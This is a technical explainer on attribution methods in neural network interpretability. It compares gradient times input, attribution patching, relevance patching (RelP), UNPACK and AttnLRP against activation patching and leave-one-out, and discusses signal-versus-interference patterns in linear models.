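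Products cause a different problem because zeroing either factor removes the whole output. When the output is 3 × 4 = 12, gradient times input assigns 12 to each factor, which correctly predicts each removal but adds up to 24. The equal split assigns 6 to each factor, which adds up to 12 but predicts only half the effect of each removal. The equal split is right if a single component supplies both factors, as can happen in a gated MLP. Removing that component lowers the output by 12, which matches its total under the equal split, while gradient times input gives it 24.

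When the effects of removing each part don't add up to the output, no complete method can predict them all. The effects add up to more than the output when the parts only work together, as the factors of a product do, and to less when one part can replace another. If the output is the larger of two activations that both equal 4, removing either one changes nothing, but a complete method still has to divide 4 between them.

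This kind of replacement happens in trained models. Nanda reports that ablating one of the heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the output causes other heads to adjust their attention patterns and compensate. The effect of the ablation then understates what the head contributed on the normal run.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's example is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes the correct next word "John". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, overwrites a single activation with its value from the other, and measures the change in the difference between the two names' logits. Circuits that work the same way on both prompts, such as those that recognize English text, contribute little to the measured change.

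Each patch needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change = (a* − a)·∇,

where a is the activation on the run that receives the patch, a* is its value on the other run, and ∇ is the gradient of the logit difference at a. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline. For patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster.

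The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from a to a*. On GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, which seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings.

The gradient of a normalized vector has no component along the vector itself, so it misses much of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. Nanda found this failure most surprising near the final layer, where little remains except normalization and the unembedding. Suppose a patch changes the stream from (7, 1) to (1, 7), and the backward vector above the normalization is (2, −1). The output falls from 2.6 to −1, a change of −3.6. The gradient at (7, 1) is (0.036, −0.252), and its inner product with the difference (−6, 6) is −1.73, less than half the true change. With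 the denominator frozen at 5, the backward vector is (0.4, −0.2) and the estimate is −3.6, which is exact here because the stream has the same root mean square before and after the patch.

Saturation can make a linear estimate miss almost all of a component's effect. If a head chooses between two tokens and the difference between their attention scores goes from −6 to 6, the attention weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998. The slope at the start is 0.0025, so the estimated rise is only 0.03. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms, because a researcher can catch false alarms by testing the highest-scoring components with real patches. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates, not for confirming them.

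### Replacing the gradient with LRP coefficients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with the backward vector from LRP. It uses the basic rule at linear layers and the same corrections as LibraGrad for normalization, activation functions and gates, but no special rule for attention. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

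They tested the method, called relevance patching or RelP, on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, the task in Nanda's example. For eight models, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the results of activation patching. In the table, AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | Residual stream, AtP | RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | RelP |
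|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
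| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP does better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching is slightly ahead. The gains are large for the residual stream, mostly large for MLP outputs, and usually small for attention outputs, where the gradient already worked well. This fits Nanda's diagnosis, since RelP changes the treatment of normalization and activation functions but not of attention.

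The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much weaker, with no correlation above 0.63. The test is also narrow, since it uses one task with fixed sentence templates. Seth and colleagues include RelP in their software library but list it among the methods they have validated only on GPT-2 with this task. Pearson correlation is unaffected by scale, so estimates that were all half the true effect would still score 1. A few components with large effects can also dominate the correlation.

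Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the scores to choose which parts of Pythia-70M to keep for a subject–verb agreement task. The parts were features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active units. The researchers kept the highest-scoring features, set the rest to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained on 100 new sentences. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps but needed only one backward pass. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

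### Interaction scores and ablation

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested a method called UNPACK on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. UNPACK freezes attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the forward pass and computes an interaction score for how strongly each component influences every later one. For a later MLP, the score is the length of the vector that the component's output produces in the MLP's first layer. For a later attention head, it is how unevenly the component's output raises the attention scores of different positions, because raising them all equally doesn't change the softmax's output.

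To check the scores, Chen and colleagues subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention layers or all later MLPs. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts text worse. Within layers, the rank correlation between a component's total interaction score and this rise averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model.

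Each within-layer correlation uses only five components, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the range of scores, and choosing them this way tends to raise correlations. More importantly, UNPACK computes interaction scores before it propagates any credit, and these scores have no sign and aren't tied to a chosen output. The result therefore supports the modest claim that cutting a component's connection to later layers does more damage when the component writes more strongly into them. It doesn't establish that shares of a logit predict the effects of removal.

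### Credit that remains without the task

UNPACK also passes credit back from a chosen logit. Chen and colleagues compared this credit with a circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small by patching individual connections. In that circuit, "S-Inhibition" heads change the queries of the name-copying heads so that they avoid copying a particular name. Among heads above layer 0, UNPACK typically ranked an S-Inhibition head first for credit through the queries, and one appeared on all 100 prompts. For credit through the keys, where the circuit has no such connection, the typical rank was 10.

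When layer 0 is included, two layer-0 heads each supply about 13% of the credit flowing into the name-copying heads, while the leading S-Inhibition head supplies 1.5%. To test whether this credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues paired each original prompt with a matching one in which no name repeats, so the model has no name to avoid. They compared each head's credit on the two versions.

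| Head feeding the S-Inhibition heads | Share of credit with the task | Without the task |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 (detects repeated names) | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| Layer 5, head 5 (detects repeated sequences) | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| Layer 0, head 3 | 8.80% | 10.44% |

Credit for the circuit's heads in later layers mostly disappeared, while credit for layer 0 stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 heads to a bias, which contributes on every prompt whether or not the task is present. They conclude that a component can make a large contribution without being causally necessary.

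Constant credit doesn't show that a component is dispensable. In Chen and colleagues' ablations, cutting early components off from later MLPs did the most damage, and two of the layer-0 heads with constant credit belong to the circuit as detectors of repeated names. A more cautious reading is that the credit and the earlier patching experiments used different baselines. Patching from a matched prompt cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, while UNPACK's credit includes it. Subtracting the credit on the matched prompt brings UNPACK's results closer to the patching results, but this requires a suitable prompt. Chen and colleagues had none for another task, in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

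In their tests on input tokens, they zeroed tokens from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest, and counted a sentence as a success if removing high-scoring tokens first hurt the prediction more. Three of the results concern the total of the scores.

Like LRP's basic rule, UNPACK divides credit in proportion to contributions. These can nearly cancel, which brings the denominator close to zero, so UNPACK sets a minimum size for it. Without the minimum, the credit adds up exactly, but UNPACK succeeded on only 53% of 15 prompts, about the same as guessing. With the minimum, some credit is lost, but it succeeded on all 15.

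In the second case, the scores added up to a meaningless number. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, but this level is arbitrary because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. AttnLRP succeeded on only 6% of sentences when it started from the raw logit, and on 99% when it started from the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

A high score on the removal test doesn't establish that a method explains the chosen output. On 300 sentences, UNPACK had the largest area between the two removal curves, 0.085, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. But Information Flow Routes, which gives the same scores whichever output is chosen, reached 0.084.

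### Removing one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the output when one input is removed. The paper proves that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, meaning that the rule can give different attributions for two ways of computing the same function. Its example is x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which a program can compute as (x₁x₂)x₃ or x₁(x₂x₃).

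| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

AttnLRP halves the relevance at each multiplication, so the last factor multiplied in receives the most, and regrouping the factors changes the scores. Standard attention doesn't allow regrouping because it places a softmax between its two products, but linear attention has no softmax and does allow it. You et al. trained a small linear-attention network on handwritten digits and ran it with both groupings. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out,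 so implementation invariance doesn't ensure that scores predict the effect of removing a part.

The next experiment used BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which has longer reviews. The "deletion gap" in the table measures how much more the output falls when tokens are removed from most to least important than when they are removed in the reverse order.

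| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP, which sends all the relevance through the values, agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are nearly tied on IMDB. When You and colleagues switched one part of the model at a time from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's, the correlation improved most in the middle and later layers. They blame AttnLRP's weaker agreement on its softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current attention scores and can miss the large change that a removal causes. But CP-LRP also drops AttnLRP's equal split of relevance between attention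 weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule. The result also may not hold for other models, since AttnLRP beat CP-LRP in Achtibat and colleagues' deletion tests on larger language models.

The last row of the table casts doubt on using leave-one-out as the standard. On IMDB, ranking tokens by the true effect of removing each one alone gives less than half the deletion gap of either LRP method, probably because long reviews state their opinion more than once. Removing one of several negative words changes little, so each gets a low leave-one-out score, even though removing all of them would change the classification. A score that divides the credit among such words predicts the effect of removing all of them better than leave-one-out does, though it is worse at predicting the effect of removing one.

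You et al. acknowledge that masking a token gives the model an input unlike its training data, which may distort the effects they measured.

### Signal and noise

A single linear unit has no gates or softmax, and its scores match the effects of removal exactly. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) raised an objection that applies even to such a unit. The paper dealt with models that infer mental states from brain recordings. Researchers often interpret the weights of these models as a map of where the relevant activity occurs.

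Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of 2 plus interference of 3, and a second picks up only the interference, so the input is (5, 3). A model with weights (1, −1) subtracts the interference and recovers the signal, 5 − 3 = 2. Gradient times input gives the sensors scores of 5 and −3, which add up to the output, 2. The second sensor's score is large even though that sensor alone carries no information about the signal.

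In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use the same weights to argue that attribution methods fail on the simplest possible network. The weights show how to extract the signal but not where it is, because the interference largely determines their direction. Multiplying the weights by the whole input therefore puts the interference into the scores, and Kindermans and colleagues think this causes the noisy maps from LRP's basic rule. They propose estimating from data how each input varies with the output, a vector they call the pattern, and using only that part of the input.

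The calculation multiplies the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights and divides by the variance of the output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a brain-recording study, applies the same transformation because sources that only help cancel noise can also have nonzero raw weights. If the signal and the interference are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4, the covariance matrix has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the output's variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The part of the input that carries the signal is the pattern times the output, or (2, 0). Multiplying each entry by its weight gives scores of 2 and 0, which also add up to 2.

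One can reply that 5 and −3 correctly describe what the model used. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the output rises from 2 to 5, as its score of −3 predicts. A score of 0 would predict no change. Kindermans and colleagues distinguish the function a model computes from the signal it detects, and gradient times input describes the function.

Their scores predict the effect of a different intervention, removing the interference itself. Both sensors then change, the input becomes (2, 0), and the output stays at 2. If the coordinates are "signal" and "interference", the output equals the signal, so the backward vector is (1, 0) and gradient times input also gives 2 and 0. The disagreement therefore partly comes from the choice of coordinates, as with wages and interest. But these coordinates come from how the inputs vary together, which the weights alone don't determine, so the pattern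 can change with the dataset even if the network doesn't.

Hidden layers can contain the same arrangement, with one unit cancelling irrelevant signal in another's output. Kindermans and colleagues tested every neuron in VGG16 and found that directions learned from data captured more information about a neuron's output than its weight vector did. They take this as evidence that much of what deep networks do is cancel distractions.

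Which scores to use depends on the decision. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon choosing where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a function originates and would be misled by a score like the −3. An engineer deciding whether the model can do without the second sensor needs the −3.
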